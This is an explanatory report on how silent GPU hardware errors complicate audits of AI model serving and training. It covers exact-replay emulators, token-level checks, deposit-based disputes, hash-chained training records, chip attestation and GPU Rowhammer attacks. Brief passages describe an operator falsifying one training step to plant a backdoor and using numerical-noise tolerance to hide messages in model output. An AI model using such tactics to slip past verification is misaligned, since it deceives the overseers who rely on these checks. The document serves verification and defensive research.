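GPUs also use built-in tables to approximate functions such as exponentials. Cankaya therefore ran every possible 32-bit input through the exponential circuit and saved the outputs in a 4-gigabyte table. The last problem was that NVIDIA's software chooses different kernels for different matrix sizes, which changes the order in which it combines results. Cankaya used a real GPU to catalog these choices, and the emulator looks them up.

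In a test with a 4,000-token text, all 71 million values the emulator calculated for an attention block matched those from an A100. The emulator also reproduced feed-forward blocks exactly on four GPU models.

The emulator covers only NVIDIA GPUs and doesn't cover training. It also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading models. Cankaya expects this to be fixable because such models need no new kind of arithmetic. For short texts on an H100, NVIDIA's software sometimes uses a proprietary kernel whose order of addition Cankaya has not worked out. In a test with 100 tokens, 37.9% of the emulator's values for one operation differed from the GPU's.

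Emulation is slow, but an operator only has to repeat a small sample of requests. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, with 6,000 tokens per request. Repeating 3,200 requests a day would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many if the emulation also copies the GPU's rounding.

### How exact repeats reveal a fault

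If healthy chips agree to the last bit, any difference shows that a chip made a mistake or that the conditions differed. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that lets others recompute a model's answers and compare them exactly. In 10,000 runs on two machines with H100s, every result matched. Some results had differed in earlier testing because of faulty memory, and the team responded by making sure that error-correcting code (ECC) was on. If the service's answers had already varied with the batch size, the team could easily have mistaken those differences for numerical noise.

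A checker has to accept slightly different results to allow for noise, so it can also accept a small hardware error. Cankaya repeated A100 calculations on an H100 to see which other changes could still be detected. A different format for the compressed weights was easy to detect, as it produced differences 21 to 27 times as large as those caused by the change of GPU. A different batch size couldn't be detected, and neither could a hardware error with an equally small effect. Many hardware errors are small, as they were on Alibaba's defective processors.

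A checker that compared only the finished text would have missed almost all of the errors from Yamamoto and Matsuura's bit flips, because the flips rarely changed the answers to trivia questions. Cankaya suggests comparing a hash of the model's internal numbers at the last layer and the last token. Because attention draws on all the earlier tokens, an error almost anywhere in the calculation should change this hash, unless rounding removes it.

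### Rare errors

If a chip makes a mistake in one run out of a million, a checker would have to repeat about three million runs (3/p, where p is the error rate per run) to be reasonably sure of finding a mistake.

The error rate per run depends on whether a run means one matrix multiplication or a whole answer. Qwen3 4B has 36 layers, each with seven weight matrices, so a 600-token answer takes about 151,000 matrix multiplications. If a chip gets one multiplication in a million wrong, about 14% of its answers contain an error, and repeating 20 of them on a healthy chip gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that every multiplication is equally likely to trigger the fault, which is often untrue of real defects.

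Finding the defective chip in a large fleet takes more work. If only one in 1,000 copies of the model runs on such a chip, the checker would have to repeat about 21,000 answers chosen at random from the whole service.

Detecting very rare errors also requires healthy chips to agree extremely reliably. The 10,000 matching EigenAI runs show with 95% confidence only that the mismatch rate is below about three in 10,000. Suppose one run in 10,000 fails to match because the operator forgot to record something, while a defective chip causes a mismatch in one run per million. About 99% of the mismatches on that chip would then be unrelated to the defect.

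### Repeating a run on the same chip

As in training, repeating a computation on the same chip won't catch a fault that causes the same mistake every time. Vosti's proof doesn't help with such faults, because it assumes the GPU works as expected. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always returned zeros would also be deterministic.

An irregular fault may not recur when a computation is repeated. Suppose a defective chip makes a particular mistake with probability q on each run, independently of other runs. If the second run is on a healthy chip, the results differ with probability q, the chance that the first run is wrong. If both runs are on the defective chip, the results differ with probability 2q(1 − q), the chance that exactly one run is wrong.

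| How often the chip makes the mistake | Mismatch on the same chip | Mismatch on a healthy chip |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 0% | 100% |
| Half the time | 50% | 50% |
| One run in 100 | 1.98% | 1% |
| One run in a million | 2 in a million | 1 in a million |

For rare errors, rerunning a computation on the same faulty chip produces about twice as many mismatches as rerunning it on a sound one, because the faulty chip has two chances to go wrong. Rerunning on the same chip is therefore useful for finding chips that fail irregularly, like those in ByteDance's AEGIS incidents. But two runs on one chip may not be independent. The Alibaba processor that failed only above 59°C could make the same mistake in both runs while hot and in neither after cooling.

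To check whether a particular result is correct, it's safer to repeat the computation on another card of the same model. Cankaya's tests suggest that healthy cards agree exactly, and two cards are unlikely to have the same manufacturing defect. The emulator is more independent still, since it repeats the computation without a GPU. But its table of exponentials came from a GPU, so a defect in that GPU's exponential circuit could have put wrong values in the table.

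## Telling a hardware fault from a false report in an audit

Suppose an operator reports a model's answer to a prompt, and an auditor runs the same model on the same prompt and gets a different answer. The operator may have used a cheaper model or altered the answer, or one of its chips may have miscalculated. The auditor's own chip could be at fault, or the operator's records could leave out something that affects rounding, such as the batch size. The mismatch alone doesn't show which of these happened.

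The auditor can check its own hardware by repeating the computation on a second card of the same model. If the second card's result matches the operator's, the error probably came from the auditor's first card. If the auditor's two results match, the cause lies with the operator or its records.

### Comparing tokens drawn with the same random numbers

Exact comparison needs detailed records, which many operators don't keep. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a test that tolerates rounding. The main version, Token-DiFR, needs the model's weights, the prompt, the answer, and the random seed, a number that software uses to generate a fixed series of random numbers.

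Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. An auditor with the same seed can generate the same random numbers, so there is almost no chance left in the choice. The test has four steps:

1. The auditor gives the model the prompt together with the operator's answer, and gets the scores for every position in one pass.
2. At each position, the auditor adds the random numbers and finds the token with the highest total. This is the expected token.
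3. The auditor subtracts the total of the token that the operator reported from the total of the expected token. The difference is the distance, and it is zero if the two tokens are the same.
4. The auditor averages the distances over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Honest runs on trusted hardware show how high to set it.

Here is an example with three tokens:

| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
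|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| dog | 4.42 | 0.90 | 5.32 |
| fox | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The expected token is "dog". If the operator reported "cat", the distance is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it reported "fox", the distance is 2.82. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one token in 10,000 had a distance that large, excluding tokens too unlikely for the software to consider.

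Over 98% of tokens typically matched exactly in honest runs. But many tokens also match when something is wrong, because the model is often nearly certain of the next token. About 92% matched when the operator used 4-bit weights, which are compressed to save memory, and at least 76% matched even with the wrong seed. The auditor therefore has to combine results from many tokens.

The next table shows how well the test worked on Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models. Each percentage is how often a batch of tokens from the altered set-up scored worse than an honest batch, so 50% is no better than guessing.

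| What the operator changed | 300 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8-bit KV cache | 92% | 100% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 56% | 77% |

(The temperature multiplies the random numbers, so a higher setting makes the choice of token more random.)

The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from different types of GPU. When the auditor used an H200, honest answers from an A100 and answers from an H200 with a compressed KV cache both had an average distance of 0.02. When both sides used H200s, the test detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens.

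The threshold also depends on what the auditor accepts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left one widely used program out of their main set of honest runs because its results on Qwen3-30B were so different, although nobody had tampered with it. They also tested five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public, and three gave answers that differed noticeably from the reference. Two of the three used an older prompt format, which is neither a hardware fault nor fraud and probably explains much of the difference.

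### A chip that alters one token in 10,000

Token-DiFR would probably not detect a chip that changes one token in 10,000, because honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B already contain dozens of mismatches per 10,000 tokens.

The size of the error is of limited help. Before choosing a token, the software usually discards the unlikely ones. If the operator reports a token that the auditor's software has discarded, the test assigns it the maximum distance. A random wrong token would usually get this score, but so do about four in 10,000 honestly reported tokens, because rounding can push a token just past the cutoff. The faulty chip would raise the count from about four to five per 10,000.

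To detect this increase with 95% probability and a 1% risk of a false alarm, the auditor would need about 700,000 tokens from the faulty chip, or almost 1,200 answers of 600 tokens each. About 70,000 tokens would be enough if the wrong tokens were not among those discarded and had distances above 4.3, which only about one in 100,000 honest tokens exceeds. Including tokens from other chips would weaken the evidence.

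The rarest fault that Karvonen and colleagues tested affected 1% of tokens. For one version of this fault, the average distance failed to separate faulty from honest runs on Qwen3-30B, but a score based only on the largest distances separated them perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

An error that leaves the token unchanged doesn't affect Token-DiFR. A second version, Activation-DiFR, can detect some of these errors. The operator saves a few numbers that summarize the model's internal state at a token, and the auditor computes the same summary for comparison. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. However, the operator has to save the summaries while the model is running, and the summaries don't show whether the model chose the token correctly.

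### Penalizing every mismatch

EigenAI, the service whose answers matched in all 10,000 test runs, uses a much stricter rule. Each operator puts down a deposit. Anyone can dispute an answer for a limited time, and a committee of verifiers then repeats the computation. The answer stands if at least two thirds of the committee reproduce it byte for byte. Otherwise the operator loses money from its deposit, and some of that money goes to the challenger and the verifiers.

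The vote protects against faults in the verifiers' chips. In a committee of nine, an honest answer survives even if three verifiers miscalculate. But the vote doesn't protect an honest operator from faults in its own chips. A defective multiplier could keep an honest run from matching, and ECC, which the service requires, wouldn't catch the error. The operator could then lose its deposit, although Alves and colleagues reason that the rule never penalizes an honest operator because honest runs always match.

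There is a reasonable case for this rule in a commercial service. The customer gets a wrong answer either way, the operator can best test its own chips, and nobody has to prove intent. The rule is less suitable if a mismatch could lead to an accusation of cheating. Cankaya, for example, is interested in agreements between rival countries to limit AI development, where a false accusation could do much more harm than a lost deposit.

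The penalty may also have to be very large. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes an audit in which the operator first commits to the intermediate results of a computation and then proves that a few randomly chosen parts are correct. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, the chance of checking any one wrong part was 3 in 161. The penalty would have to be at least 54 times the gain from cheating to deter it, or 537 times if the auditor checks only a tenth of the answers. Such an audit would rarely catch an honest operator's defective chip, but when it did, the operator would face the same penalty as a cheater.

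Lim and Yong also found that repeated runs don't always give the same output. They set up the same 1.1-billion-parameter model ten times. Each time, they ran it three times on the same input and compared the second and third runs with the first. The tokens differed in four of the 20 comparisons. They attribute this to the order of floating-point operations on the GPU but have not identified the kernel responsible. Under EigenAI's rule, an honest operator with this set-up would fail about one check in five.

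The paper lists only one GPU for these runs, so a defective card is another possible cause. Repeating the runs on a second card would have helped settle the question.

### Proofs that tolerate some errors

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a system in which the operator publishes a proof about each answer without revealing the model's weights. The proof covers a random sample of the calculations. Each sampled result must be within a margin of the correct value, and the operator commits in advance to rules that set this margin based on the rounding in its software.

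By default, the proof guarantees detection only if at least half of the prompt computation, the generated-text computation, or the token choices is wrong. This takes 315 samples. Lowering the limit from half to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work. The proof is already slow at the default setting. On a small model, a version with about half as many samples as the default took roughly 100 times as long as generating the answer.

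Smaller errors fall outside the guarantee, but they can still make a proof fail if the sample includes them. Suppose a defective chip spoils 0.1% of the computation for the generated text. The default is 105 samples from that part, so the chance of including a wrong result is about 10%. The chance is somewhat higher in practice because each sample also covers some of the calculations that led up to it. An honest operator would usually pass despite such a fault, but the same tolerance inevitably leaves some room for a dishonest operator.

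An honest operator can also fail an audit because of a software setting. With PyTorch's default settings, 2,268 of 3,024 sets of results from two kinds of matrix multiplication in Qwen3-0.6B were outside the allowed margin, by a factor of up to 31, because the software stored partial sums with too little precision. After Song changed the setting, all 392,928 calculations checked on two small models were within the margin.

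Song requires the operator to announce an outage if hardware breaks down. If a calculation falls outside the margin, the operator has to disclose this and fix or withdraw the whole configuration. A silent hardware error would fall under the second rule because it looks like a numerical problem in the software. Withdrawing a configuration that runs on thousands of chips is a drastic response to one bad chip, so the operator would first need a way to tell whether a chip was responsible.

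### How many mismatches defective chips can explain

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, runs each answer on one of them, and keeps records good enough for healthy chips to agree exactly. The auditor repeats 3,200 randomly chosen answers, the daily number in Cankaya's cost estimate. If 0.1% of the operator's reports are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup> ≈ 96%

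and the auditor should expect about 3.2 mismatches.

Now suppose the operator is honest, but one chip in 10,000 is defective and spoils 1% of its outputs. The expected number of mismatches is

3,200 × (1/10,000) × (1/100) ≈ 0.003

An auditor who did this every day would find a mismatch about once every ten months.

The table compares the two explanations under the assumptions that the number of defective chips varies by chance around an average of one and that false reports are spread evenly across all the chips.

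| What the auditor finds in one audit | Chance if the operator is honest | Chance if 0.1% of reports are false | How strongly it favors false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mismatch | 0.32% | 13% | 41 to 1 |
| Two mismatches on the same chip | 0.0005% | 0.002% | 4 to 1 |
| Two mismatches on different chips | 0.0005% | 21% | 41,000 to 1 |

The odds that the operator cheated depend on both these ratios and how common cheating is. If the auditor initially thinks there is a 1% chance that an operator makes false reports at this rate, one mismatch raises it to 29%. Two mismatches on different chips raise it to 99.8%, but two on the same chip raise it to only 4%, because evenly spread false reports would rarely involve the same chip twice.

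A hardware fault is therefore a plausible explanation for a rare mismatch, or for several on one device, but a poor one for mismatches on many devices.

### When this reasoning fails

The result depends heavily on how common defects are. Suppose each answer runs on eight chips and, as Meta estimates, one chip in 1,000 is defective. The expected number of mismatches from an honest operator then rises from 0.003 to 0.26 per audit, which gives a 23% chance of at least one. Two mismatches on different groups of chips would favor false reports by less than 10 to 1, compared with 41,000 to 1 before. An auditor therefore needs a measured fault rate for the operator's type of chip.

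Incomplete records are probably a bigger problem than defective chips. The highest mismatch rate consistent with EigenAI's tests is about three honest answers in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 3,200 would produce about one mismatch, which is 300 times as many as the defective chips cause in the first example. Missing records, or a software bug like the compiler fault that affected Claude, would also cause mismatches on many devices, just as false reports would.

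The auditor can test for missing information by repeating the computation with a few other likely batch sizes or software versions. If one of them reproduces the operator's result bit for bit, the records were probably wrong and the chip was probably fine.

A design flaw shared by every chip of a model is harder to detect. It could affect the whole fleet at once, which breaks the assumption that defects are independent. If the auditor uses the same model of chip, its results may contain the same error and match the reported ones.

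A sample of 3,200 can also miss rarer false reports. If 0.01% of reports are false, the chance of catching at least one falls from 96% to 27%.

### Inspecting the suspect chip

To find out whether a chip was at fault, the auditor has to know which chips worked on the answer. EigenAI's receipts identify the GPU only by its generation, such as H100. It would be more useful to record the serial number of every chip involved. The operator should have to make this record before it learns which answers the auditor will check, so that it can't choose a chip to blame afterwards.

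If the auditor's other cards all disagree with the operator's result, the next step is to recompute more of the suspect chip's past outputs. If the chip corrupts 1% of its outputs, recomputing 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding another mismatch. If the chip is healthy and the operator falsely reports 0.1% of its outputs, the chance is only 26%.

The operator should also take the chip out of service and keep it unchanged so that the auditor can run the disputed request on it. If the chip reproduces the wrong result bit for bit, a hardware fault is almost certainly the cause, because a false report would be very unlikely to match the chip's error by chance.

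If the chip gives the right answer, it may still be faulty, since some defects appear only rarely or when the chip is hot. The inspector should repeat the request many times, at the original temperature and under a similar load. Even if every answer is right, the inspector shouldn't treat that as proof that the operator lied.

This uncertainty gives a dishonest operator an excuse, but using it often would be expensive. In the example with 10,000 chips and daily audits, an operator that falsified 0.1% of its reports and blamed the hardware every time would have to hand over about three chips a day. That is almost 1,200 a year, or 12% of its fleet, compared with about one for an honest operator.

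## Signed training records and attested chips when the computation is wrong

An auditor can check a deployed model's answers one at a time. Training is harder to audit because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so one miscalculation changes everything after it. The auditor needs a record of the run and some assurance that the operator didn't rewrite it.

### A record that shows later changes

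A hash chain gives this assurance. A hash is a kind of checksum for which, in practice, nobody can find different data with the same value. After each training step, the operator writes an entry with a hash of the new weights and a hash of the previous entry:

entry<sub>n</sub> = (hash of the weights after step n, hash of entry<sub>n−1</sub>)

If the operator later changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Updating the hash in entry 501 creates the same mismatch with entry 502, and so on to the last entry. If the operator signs the last entry and gives the auditor a copy when training ends, the auditor can detect a change to any earlier entry.

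The hash chain protects whatever the operator recorded, even if it is wrong. Suppose a defective chip computes 12 × 12 as 152. An honest operator records 152, hashes the entry and signs it, and every link in the chain is valid. ECC likewise can't detect that a value was already wrong when it was stored. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn in *ReplayAudit* that a valid hash alone doesn't show that the operator carried out the training correctly. Checking that requires repeating at least part of the training.

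### Early ways to check training

In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the trainer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used. A verifier then repeats the parts of training in which the weights changed most. Because of numerical noise, the verifier has to accept weights that are only close to the saved ones.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, point out that later researchers forged such records by exploiting this tolerance. The method also needs about 2.8 gigabytes of storage for each saved step of GPT-2. A silent error that inflates a gradient causes a large change in the weights, so the verifier would probably repeat that step and catch the error. The verifier would have no reason to pick out a step with a small error, which might fall within the tolerance even if the verifier repeated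 the step.

Proof-of-training-data, a method from 2023, checks which data the trainer used. It assumes that a model temporarily fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so saved weights carry traces of recent training data. Srivastava and colleagues say the method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but its assumption may not always hold. The method is a poor test of the arithmetic, because a model with one slightly wrong gradient would still fit its recent data.

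Some newer methods still allow for noise. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients within a margin based on the differences between honest runs on different chips. This means the auditor doesn't need the same hardware as the trainer, but small hardware errors can again go unnoticed.

### Making different GPUs agree

Srivastava and colleagues wanted the trainer and the auditor to get exactly the same weights on different types of GPU. In their method, both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's results to 32 bits. Numerical noise mostly affects the last digits, which the rounding removes.

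Rounding to a shorter format fails to remove small differences between GPUs when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two numbers that the format can represent. For example, if the format held only whole numbers and the trainer's GPU got 2.4999 while the auditor's got 2.5001, the results would round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, in this case "down", and the auditor rounds the same way to get 2.

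The auditor can't copy every rounding direction, though. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both would normally round to 2, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1. The trainer marks such values "ignore", so each log entry is "up", "down" or "ignore". Five entries have 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible combinations, so they fit into one byte, which has 256 possible values.

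The researchers tested the method on three types of NVIDIA GPU with two small models, GPT-2 and an image classifier. The trainer's and auditor's weights matched exactly for every pair of GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per step, or 2 terabytes over 100,000 steps. The auditor used fewer than one in ten million of the logged directions, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones the auditor will need.

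Srivastava and Boneh also worked on Hawkeye, the program that copies a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. Hawkeye doesn't need the log that the 2024 method stores. Badash and colleagues name the storage this log requires as a drawback of that method.

If the weights don't match, the trainer and the auditor compare their records to find the first step where the records differ. A judge can then penalize the trainer for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm. The judge could therefore penalize an honest auditor whose machine has a defective chip.

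### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, reduce the judge's work much further. A client gives the same training job to two or more companies. If their final weights differ, a referee with little computing power looks for the first disagreement in two stages:

1. The companies send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs. The companies repeat the segment before it with more frequent checkpoints, and continue in this way until only one training step is left.
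2. The companies repeat that step and send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in it. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.

If the companies performed different operations or used different inputs, the referee can use the client's instructions and the earlier hashes to work out which was right. If they got different outputs from the same inputs, the referee repeats that one operation. The client gets the right result as long as at least one company computed everything correctly.

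The comparison works only if healthy GPUs produce identical results, so the researchers wrote a software library called RepOps that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. The table shows how much longer some tasks took with RepOps. All the tests used 32-bit numbers and a single GPU.

| Task | GPU | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | A100 | 67% |
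| Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | T4 (older and smaller) | 374% |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | A100 | 126% |
| Training DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters | A100 | 312% |

Two companies also each have to do the full training run, so training the small Llama model on A100s takes at least 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run. That is still far less than a cryptographic proof would need, since Arun and colleagues expect proving a computation to take at least 10,000 times as much computing as running it.

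Arun and colleagues call the company that loses the dispute dishonest. They mention that companies could suffer "related faults", for example if they use the same data center, but the referee has no separate verdict for a broken chip.

### One silent error in 100,000 steps

Suppose an honest operator trains a model for 100,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000. At step 40,000, a defective chip gets one matrix multiplication wrong. Nobody notices, and training continues from the slightly wrong weights.

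A second company now repeats the whole run on healthy chips. Its weights match the operator's up to step 39,999 and differ at every later step, so the operator's run looks wrong for 60% of its length, although the chip made only one mistake.

The referee finds that the checkpoints match at step 39,000 but not at step 40,000, so the mistake must be in the 1,000 steps between them. Both companies repeat those steps and send a hash after every ten. Only the last of these hashes differs, so they repeat the final ten steps and send a hash after each. Each company has now repeated 1,010 steps, about 1% of the run. The referee then finds the multiplication, repeats it, and sees that the operator's output was wrong. The referee's own chip could be faulty too, but the referee can easily repeat a single operation on several machines.

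The referee still doesn't know why the output was wrong. An operator who replaced the correct numbers would leave the same evidence as a hardware fault, a wrong output from agreed inputs. An operator might falsify just one step in 100,000 to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to certain inputs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few pieces of data can be enough to do this.

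An auditor can also rerun only some segments of the run, starting each from the operator's saved checkpoint. This check would pass 99 of the 100 segments. The steps after 40,000 were calculated correctly from wrong weights, so they match when the auditor starts from those same weights. An auditor who picks ten segments at random has only a 10% chance of finding the error. If the operator had cheated in 30 segments, the chance of finding at least one of them would be 98%. Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating but usually miss a single error, whatever its cause.

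An honest record of a large run would probably contain several such errors. At ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, the 54 days of Llama 3 training would have had about 11. A rule that rejects any run with a wrong step would probably reject most honest runs of that size.

### Auditable runs so far

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, the company behind Verde, trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that anyone can audit. They trained it for 80,957 steps on 48 H100s, published a hash for every step and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. With an extended version of RepOps, a volunteer can repeat any step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the same bits.

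The team hopes many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run. Most steps took the cluster about 28 seconds, or about 22 minutes of work for a single H100. Other volunteers should confirm any mismatch before it counts.

Donaghy and colleagues say training was about five times slower than usual, but that comparison leaves out the time needed to compute the hashes. With hashing on, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for ordinary software, so training was nearly seven times slower. ByteDance made its training reproducible with almost no loss of speed, but only on its own type of hardware.

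Engineering problems interrupted the OPEN-1B run, which the team completed in seven parts. After each restart, the team repeated some steps and compared their hashes with the earlier ones, which could also reveal an intermittent hardware fault. But the whole run used only about 32,000 GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate of silent error incidents, the chance of at least one in a run that size would be about 1 in 60, so OPEN-1B is a poor test of how an audit handles such errors.

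*ReplayAudit* covers fine-tuning, where a full audit is more practical. Its auditor gives extra attention to steps with unusual changes in the prediction error or the weights, and chooses which steps to check only after the operator has sealed the record. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran 100 training steps and planted three false entries in the record. A random audit of ten steps found one of them, where the operator had reported a weight change of zero and the auditor calculated 0.085. The audit stopped there after 145 seconds, while the training had taken 363. Separate checks aimed at the other two entries found both.

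In tests on a smaller model, looking for unusual steps cut the time for an audit by 49% and 67% when the operator had secretly raised the learning rate, but increased it by 38% when the operator had skipped updates. These comparisons assumed that the auditor knew how many steps the operator had altered, which it normally wouldn't. Most silent errors would probably also be hard to find this way, since only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure in training.

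### What attestation adds

Once a referee has traced an error to one multiplication, an inspector could examine the chip that performed it, as in a dispute about a model's answer. The inspector would first need to know which of the training cluster's thousands of chips that was.

To support attestation, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a statement of its identity and a hash of the software loaded on it. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If the training record also links each part of the work to an attested chip, an auditor can identify the suspect chip and rule out a different chip model or software version as the cause of a mismatch.

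Attestation doesn't test a chip's arithmetic. The signed statement covers the chip's identity and software, and neither changes when a wire in the multiplier wears out. A chip that computes 12 × 12 as 152 can produce the same valid attestation as it did before the fault.

An operator could partly close this gap by building checks, such as the row sums ByteDance uses, into the attested software. The attestation would then show that the software included these checks, but the checks would still miss some faults.

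Attestation also depends on the keys staying secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. The attacker could then sign statements about software that never ran.

A cryptographic proof covers the arithmetic, because a wrong product would violate the equations the proof must satisfy. But one such system took 22 minutes for a single training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Srivastava and colleagues' method took about six seconds per step to train and audit the same type of network.

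### Flipping bits on purpose

Attackers can also cause hardware errors deliberately, as *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed. The attack used Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets a program disturb bits in neighboring memory that it isn't allowed to change. People had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computers for more than a decade, but nobody had demonstrated it on a separate graphics card before.

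The researchers produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. In each of five image classifiers, flipping one bit in the exponent of a single weight reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%. The researchers assumed that the attacker and the victim shared a GPU and that ECC was off. ECC would have corrected single flips, and NVIDIA recommends turning it on as the main defense.

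Later attacks were more powerful. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists three that used flipped bits to take control of the whole computer. The paper's own attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with ECC off, compared with at most 758 for the earlier attacks.

With that many flips, several can land in the same small group of bits. On an A6000 with ECC on, double flips that ECC couldn't repair crashed the GPU about once an hour. Three flips can cause a silent error, in which ECC "corrects" the wrong bit and reports no problem. The researchers also took control of a computer with ECC on. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in April 2026 and concluded that GPUs need stronger defenses than ECC.

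All these flips were in GDDR6, the type of memory in many workstation GPUs. Data-center GPUs such as the H100 use a different type, so the results don't show that large training clusters are equally vulnerable. An operator can also keep untrusted programs off its GPUs, which removes the shared access that GPUHammer relied on.

A hash chain is more useful against memory corruption than against a defective multiplier. An operator who hashes the weights again before each step and compares the result with the last entry in the chain will detect a change in memory between steps. But the hash doesn't show whether the change was accidental, so an auditor who traces a mismatch to a flipped bit can't rule out tampering.

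### Agreements between rival countries

Countries that agree to limit AI development would need a way to check on each other. Cankaya cites two 2025 reports on how to do this, one by Baker and colleagues at RAND and one by Harack and colleagues at Oxford. Cankaya's own proposal is designed for an operator that follows the rules only when it would probably be caught breaking them. Such an operator could use any tolerance for numerical noise to hide messages in a model's output or run secret computations alongside the reported ones.

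Cankaya argues that exact matching makes verification a simple pass or fail, and that a mismatch leaves no "plausible deniability". That conclusion holds only if the chips compute correctly.

Cankaya's proposal covers deployed models, but its rule would be especially harsh if applied to training. Suppose a country trains a model on 100,000 GPUs for 100 days, with one step every 20 seconds. The run would take 432,000 steps and 240 million GPU-hours, and at ByteDance's rate it would have about 123 silent error incidents. If each incident corrupts one step and inspectors repeat a random 1% of the steps, they should expect about 1.2 mismatches even if the country is honest. Falsifying 0.1% of the steps would add about 4.3 mismatches.

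The table compares three rules for when to accuse the country of cheating. The third assumes that the country finds and corrects 80% of its own errors before it signs the record.

| Rule | Chance of accusing an honest country | Chance of catching the false steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any mismatch | 71% | More than 99% |
| Five or more mismatches | 0.9% | 65% |
| Three or more, after the country's own checks | 0.2% | 83% |

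Better error checking during training lets the inspectors set a lower limit without falsely accusing honest countries more often. They would have to base the limit on measured fault rates, which the inspected country would have an incentive to exaggerate.

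## AI hardware that nobody repairs: spare GPUs and computers in orbit

When ByteDance or Google finds a defective chip, a technician can replace it. Large clusters keep spare GPUs ready so that training can continue during the repair. A satellite has no technician, so the chips it carries at launch have to last its whole life.

### Idle GPUs in Meta's Prometheus cluster

Prometheus, a cluster that Meta is building in Ohio, already has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that they equal 536,000 H100s in computing power. On October 20, 2026, The Register reported that more than 11% of the GPUs had failed or were spares held in case another failed. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, retells this report in *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026) and adds that in each group of 72 GPUs, 64 are in use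 and eight are in reserve.

Eight out of 72 is 11.1%, so the planned reserve accounts for almost the whole figure. The figure doesn't mean that 11% of the GPUs are broken.

Meta introduced the reserve because one failed GPU could interrupt training on its whole rack. A spare now takes over, which shortens the interruption but doesn't prevent it. Meta also trains several copies of the model in parallel, so a failure can stop one copy while the others continue.

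*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours during the training of Meta's Muse Wonder models, and one per 54,000 since then. The Llama 3 run had one per 51,000, so the rate per GPU has hardly changed, but the clusters have grown. At the latest rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour.

(According to ServerNews, Meta cut interruptions from about 1,000 a day per 8,000 GPUs to about 11. One per 54,000 GPU-hours would be fewer than four a day, so the two figures probably count different things.)

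### How a spare takes over

Meta's engineers use a mathematical model to decide how many spares they need. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) applies it to 1,024 racks, or about 74,000 GPUs. Each rack holds 36 trays with two GPUs each. A tray runs for 20,000 hours on average (more than two years) before it fails, but with almost 37,000 trays, one fails about every 33 minutes.

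The recovery has four steps:

1. Monitoring software detects the failure, which takes 60 seconds in the model.
2. The job stops, and a spare takes the place of the failed tray.
3. The GPUs load the latest checkpoint. The system saves one every 250 seconds, so it loses about two minutes of work on average.
4. The job restarts, which takes six minutes.

Each failure therefore costs about nine minutes. The failed tray returns to service after an average of 24 hours.

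Meta could instead keep only whole racks in reserve. A failed tray would then take its entire rack out of the job, and Meta would need 8.6% of its racks as spares. With four spare trays in every rack, it needs only 1.4% of its racks as additional spares. That leaves more GPUs idle overall, but the working GPUs can use the idle ones' share of the power and run 3.4% faster. In the model, the cluster does about 2% more work with spare trays in every rack.

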